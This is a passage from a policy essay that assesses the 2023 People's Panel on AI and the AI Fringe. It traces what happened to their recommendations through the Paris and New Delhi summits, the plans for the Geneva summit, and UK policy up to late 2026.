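The last of these is clear enough to write into law. The others need more work because, although almost everyone opposes the "abuse" of personal data, people disagree about what counts as abuse. All of them concern uses of AI that already existed or were easy to imagine in 2023. Connected by Data wrote that social media platforms frequently risked crossing them.

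On Friday morning the members reviewed the Fringe and the summit together. They were glad to have heard about creative work, education, jobs, elections, the need for regulation, and the politics of AI, including that not everyone thinks AI is a good idea. They also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's acknowledgement that AI safety matters, and the comparisons with safety in aviation and nuclear power.

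The Panel's members had wanted to hear more about the current harms of AI, particularly through social media, the power that technologists hold, climate change, and how citizens should be involved. The summit's critics were raising similar concerns. But the members also thought the week had offered too little practical detail on safety systems to deal with AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". The open letter, which Connected by Data had helped to coordinate, had dismissed talk of remote existential risks as speculation.

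This request is more significant because little in the programme encouraged the members to make it. The experts named in the bulletins were mostly politicians, executives, social scientists and campaigners, and none appeared as a specialist in biological weapons or loss of control. The members followed the summit's discussions of these subjects mainly through recordings. This may also explain why they made no specific recommendation about severe risks, although a global governing body could address such risks.

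### What eleven volunteers could show

The Panel could not measure what share of the public holds a view. Even if its 11 members had been a perfectly random sample, a six-to-five vote among them would have been compatible with support from anywhere between about a quarter and four-fifths of the population. A poll measures this much better. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* covered 1,090 adults in the UK that October, and 76% of them agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. The survey also showed that the Panel's interest in weapons of mass destruction was shared more widely. In nearly all of the nine countries surveyed, more than half were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-designed biological weapons and humans losing control of AI.

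The sample was also not random, because people chose to join the list and then chose to answer the invitation. The Sortition Foundation could correct for age or region, but hardly for enthusiasm about taking part in public decisions, which is probably common on such a list. Connected by Data campaigns for public participation in decisions, and both it and the Mozilla Foundation had signed the open letter. Given these participants and organisations, it is unsurprising that the second and fifth recommendations ask for more citizen involvement and for the Panel itself to continue. They are weak evidence of what the wider public wants. This doubt does not apply to the recommendations for a flight recorder and a training fund.

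Chwalisz's *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* sets out the standards of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They call for an equal chance of selection, at least four full days together in person, and a public authority that promises to respond. The Panel met over four days, but the first was a half-day and the last included an afternoon of presentation. No public authority had commissioned the Panel or promised to respond. Connected by Data estimated that the members had discussed AI for about six hours by Thursday evening.

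The public record also comes largely from people with a stake in the project. Davies wrote most of the bulletins, and Connected by Data edited the Panel's chapter in the Perspectives paper. Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe, had a seat on the Panel's advisory group. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which was also on the advisory group, paid for an independent evaluation. Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* is one of the few accounts in an outside publication. In it, Panel member Margaret Colling said that she had never expected to form cohesive opinions on such a technical subject, and that the group had felt excited and empowered. Her account of her own experience is believable, but it does not show whether the Panel's advice was good.

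The organisers acknowledged some of this in the Perspectives paper, writing that no single group can speak for the entire public and that the members did not agree on everything. They defended the method as serving a different purpose from a survey. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*, argued that deliberation goes deeper than polling and gives people's considered opinions. At a later event hosted by Connected by Data, Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that large surveys are useful but that deliberation suits questions with difficult trade-offs. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, admitted she had worried that six weeks of preparation would not do deliberation justice, but concluded that the speed had created momentum and that her team had kept to its principles.

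Their defence is partly persuasive. A poll could not have produced the flight recorder idea, because respondents can only choose among the answers the pollster offers. The week also showed that people with no technical background can ask useful questions about AI after a few days, which some experts had doubted. One member, Janet Wiegold, recalled hearing at a session that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology. She thought the Panel could still ask what value the technology had and whether society wanted it.

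Tennison and Davies also proposed dealing with the problem of size by holding many small discussions in schools, hospitals and neighbourhoods instead of seeking broad but shallow participation, because so much depends on the setting. People might accept software that sends police patrols to streets with many burglaries, for example, but reject it if it leads to more stop and search in areas with large ethnic minority communities. This argument works well for decisions that a school or a police force can make for itself, but less well for the release of a powerful new model, which a single company can decide for everyone. The Panel's first recommendation was for a global body, which suggests that its members saw this difficulty and did not simply repeat their organisers' views.

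## What became of the proposals after 2023

No government body had to answer the Panel, so its members and organisers had to find audiences for the recommendations themselves.

### The Panel's later work

In December 2023 two members, Janet and Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit and presented the recommendations there. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* also lists smaller engagements in early 2024. Janet spoke at a regional conference on AI in education at Truro High School, and several members joined a workshop on how communities could shape the technology that schools adopt.

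The members also kept meeting on Zoom every month, which the organisers had not planned. Connected by Data promised staff time for this only until the end of March 2024 and appealed for sponsors. The Panel seems to have stopped working as a group around then. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2024–25* mentions blog posts by two Panel members, Margaret and June, but the organisation said it was still hearing from the public through a different group.

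This was the advisory panel of Public Voices in AI, a year-long research project within the Responsible AI UK programme. Its six members were chosen from people with experience of public engagement on AI, and it met from July 2024 until early 2025, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. Two of them, Margaret and Sharif, had very probably been members of the 2023 Panel. In November 2024 the six commented on early design ideas from the team behind the government's new digital centre, so officials heard their views while the plans could still change. Those plans were for digital government, not the regulation of AI.

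The advisory panel is the best-documented result of the 2023 experiment, since Connected by Data says the commission followed its success with the People's Panel. There is much less evidence of an effect on policy. In its annual report, the organisation takes credit for getting continuous engagement with civil society written into the technology department's blueprint for digital government. The technology secretary also gave its founder, Jeni Tennison, a seat on an advisory panel. Any credit the organisation deserves belongs to its wider lobbying, and nothing links it to the recommendations that the People's Panel's 11 members made in a week in 2023. Connected by Data also counts a Tony Blair Institute paper that recommended public engagement as a sign of its influence, but it acknowledges in the same report that the paper did not cite it directly, and many organisations were recommending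 public engagement by then.

### A citizens' review at every summit

The organisers' main proposal was that every future AI summit should have a citizens' review alongside it, paid for by the event's sponsors. In its reflections on the project, Connected by Data argued that this would take a small share of a summit's budget and that a summit gives a discussion a natural focus. It accepted that such reviews might give the public a voice without making them decision-makers. The Panel had asked for more in its second recommendation, which was for citizens to work with government on the decisions. The organisers' proposal is much easier for a host government to accept, but there is no sign that any host has accepted it.

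Connected by Data also wrote a guide to the options for a global citizens' assembly on AI, which would bring together randomly selected people from many countries. The idea fits the Panel's first recommendation, for a global body that includes citizens. But before the Paris summit of February 2025, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argued for local and regional engagement instead, because it considered deliberation most likely to produce results there. The People's Panel gives this objection some support. Its members shared a country and a language, yet no authority was obliged to reply to them. A global assembly would have the same problem on a larger scale unless a body such as the UN agreed in advance to respond.

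### The Fringe after Bletchley

The AI Fringe returned to the British Library for half a day in June 2024 to discuss the summit that South Korea had co-hosted in Seoul the month before. Speakers came from Britain, South Korea and France. At the event, Gina Neff, director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, criticised the lack of civil society and of issues from the global south at Bletchley, according to the centre's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024). The centre hoped that the Paris summit would include more voices from civil society.

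In Paris the Fringe was an officially accredited side event of the summit, whereas in 2023 its organisers had stressed that it was separate from the government's event. Its aims had hardly changed. An invitation from the law firm Clifford Chance, *2025 – Delivering Trustworthy AI in Challenging Times*, describes bringing sectors together and including less represented voices, and mentions 26 partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Open Data Institute. But the firm called its session "exclusive" and warned that places were limited. The speakers were an official from the French data protection authority and executives from SoftBank and the French AI company LightOn, and one of the topics was privacy as a competitive advantage. Other Paris sessions may have been more open, but this one was a professional seminar and had little in common with the week of public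 talks in 2023.

Connected by Data co-hosted a different side event in Paris, on strengthening civil society in global AI governance. Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI Governance* lists it for the same morning as the Clifford Chance panel.

The Fringe's event for the New Delhi summit of February 2026 took place in London. Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK* advertised a panel discussion and drinks, with speakers from government, industry, academia and civil society who had been in India. The event was a debrief, so it could not serve the Fringe's 2023 purpose of broadening the summit's own conversation.

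### Wider agendas in Paris and New Delhi

The summits did broaden after Bletchley. In Seoul the priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the five themes the French government chose for Paris: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 800 people from companies, research and campaign groups took part in preparatory groups from the summer of 2024. This was a large change from Bletchley, where one roundtable covered nearly all of AI's effects on society.

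France also consulted the public. Anyone could go online, suggest ways of making AI benefit society and vote on other people's suggestions. The organisers' *Report of the citizen consultation* (2024) gives the number of participants as 11,661, about a thousand times as many as the Panel had. They made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, about ten each, according to the results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* The participants were self-selected, and most of them probably spent minutes on it, whereas the Panel's members spent days.

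In *Citizens and Experts Unite*, The Future Society, which ran a parallel consultation of over 200 experts, called the whole process a first for a global AI summit. Its summary of the results includes international scientific cooperation on AI risks, clear thresholds for oversight, and AI education for everyone, which the Panel had also wanted. The organisers promised to pass the results to the summit's working groups, but whether the groups changed anything because of them is not documented.

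The critics of 2023 had asked for a broader agenda and for public involvement, and in Paris they got a version of each, but it is unclear whether they brought this about. Connected by Data had contact with The Future Society as a co-host of the side event in Paris, but that event took place three months after the online consultation had closed. France also had its own reasons to broaden the agenda. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change as a move from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. A government that wants its economy to use more AI would naturally put work, culture and public services on the programme, even without an open letter to Rishi Sunak.

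The critics had also wanted a broader agenda in order to restrain harmful uses of AI. The Paris summit went some way towards this. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* welcomed a pledge that covered the rights of data workers, the people who label and clean the data that companies use to train models. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, credited the summit with making the sustainability of AI a lasting subject of international politics. But they complained about "billion-dollar promises", and they asked in their subtitle whether Paris had been a missed opportunity, the phrase that the open letter had used about Bletchley.

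India held the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026 and organised it around people, planet and progress, according to Digital India's *India–AI Impact Summit 2026*. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the first in the series to take place in the global south. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), an account of a workshop with more than 65 participants from five regions, says organisations from poorer countries took part in a way they had not at earlier summits. The location is enough to explain much of that. The Panel in London had asked for the global south to have a part in regulation, but India had little need of that suggestion. Taking part did not necessarily give these organisations a say in the outcome. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following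 India's AI Impact Summit* argued that civil society needed a place where governments negotiate and draft the official texts, as well as on discussion panels.

### Did the broader summits lose sight of severe risks?

The scientist Yoshua Bengio also thought the Paris summit had missed an opportunity, but for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that AI posed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for more focus and urgency. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported both complaints and a reply from Rebecca Finlay, the head of Partnership on AI. She was confident that important safety discussions were taking place, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress, because the right people had come from industry, civil society, academia and government.

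Finlay concedes the main point in reply. Safety researchers can talk to each other at any conference, but only a summit can get governments and companies to commit themselves. Bletchley had produced few such commitments, though they included a voluntary agreement on testing.

It is less clear that the breadth of the agenda was to blame. Trust in AI was one of the five themes, and the French hosts could have used it to press for stronger commitments on severe risks while other sessions dealt with work and culture. But the political conditions were unfavourable. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. Stanford HAI quoted the remark in *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* and complained that safety had become an afterthought. Vance was not setting safety aside in favour of workers or people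 whom an algorithm had treated unfairly. The signatories of the 2023 letter and Bengio both faced governments that were more interested in adopting AI than in restraining it.

Still, the defenders of Bletchley's narrow focus were right that other forums already existed for most social effects of AI but not for frontier risks. When later summits took on social issues as well, frontier risks lost much of the only forum they had.

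The workshop in *Collective Stewardship* gave a better answer than Finlay's. Its participants wanted the next summit to address biometric surveillance, data taken without consent, and the energy and water use of data centres, as well as longer-term frontier risks. They also proposed a public register of commitments, with named owners, deadlines and some independent monitoring. The register would be as useful for promises to test models for bioweapons risks as for promises to protect data workers. It would also address the lack of any later check on whether commitments are kept, a weakness that both sets of critics kept finding.

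### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications promises in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) to hold consultations beforehand, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. One early online consultation drew 55 submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The published plan does not mention randomly selected citizens. Participants in the May 2026 workshop asked Switzerland to let civil society help set the agenda, to pay for travel and to help with visas, the obstacle Linda Bonyo had raised at the Fringe in 2023.

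If the Swiss government did want a citizens' review, there are already people in Switzerland who could run one. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers chose them from respondents to a survey of 734 people, seeking a mix of ages, education levels, cantons and levels of interest in politics. The assembly met over two weekends and made 20 proposals, including dedicated legislation, better public awareness of the risks and help with retraining, all of which the People's Panel had also wanted. The Swiss project appears to have had no connection with Connected by Data, so the overlap is modest evidence that the Panel's conclusions did not simply come from its organisers.

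### British law and the AI Safety Institute

Britain has not passed the comprehensive AI law that civil society wanted. Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised a narrower law that would put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Connected by Data worked with Demos and the Ada Lovelace Institute on a briefing whose title, *The Frontier AI Bill and…?*, alluded to that narrow scope. Parliament had not passed the narrower law either by the start of December 2026.

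Parliament did change the rules on automated decisions, with mixed results at best for the rejected loan applicants in the open letter. Connected by Data says that campaigning by its network of over 100 civil society participants helped to stop a Conservative data bill that would have weakened protections. The campaigning may have helped, but the early election also came before the bill could pass. Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, still gave organisations more freedom to use software to make significant decisions about people, but it kept the right to contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

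The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. It said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Civil society had complained that the institute's remit was too narrow, and the government had now narrowed it further by excluding bias, a subject on which the institute had given a presentation at Bletchley. The institute would still work on some present-day harms, since criminals were already using AI to make such images, but someone rejected by a biased hiring system would have to turn to a regulator instead.

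### A formal role for citizens

The idea of putting randomly selected citizens on AI bodies came up at Bletchley before the Panel made any recommendations. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the roundtable on AI and society, relayed calls for it when she reported on the discussion. The Panel's members saw recordings of the groups' reports before writing their recommendations, so if either influenced the other, the summit is more likely to have influenced the Panel.

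Three years later, Britain has no national AI body with such members, but people are still proposing similar things. A 2026 University of Edinburgh report made recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments on AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The university announced it under the title *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The recommendations came from a one-day event with 99 participants, which the university called a stakeholder assembly. These stakeholders were recommending a citizens' assembly, much as Connected by Data had done, and the decision again lay with governments that had not commissioned the advice.

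On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, and that the government plans legislation.

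Some of Burnham's proposals resemble what people asked for in 2023. Incident reporting shares a purpose with the Panel's flight recorder, and civil society wanted independent testing. But his central worry, that people could lose control of advanced systems, was on the official programme at Bletchley, and there is no record that his proposals came from the Fringe or the Panel. His principle also doesn't specify which humans should be in control. A company whose executives could switch off its models at any time would satisfy it, but the Panel had wanted citizens to share in the decisions.
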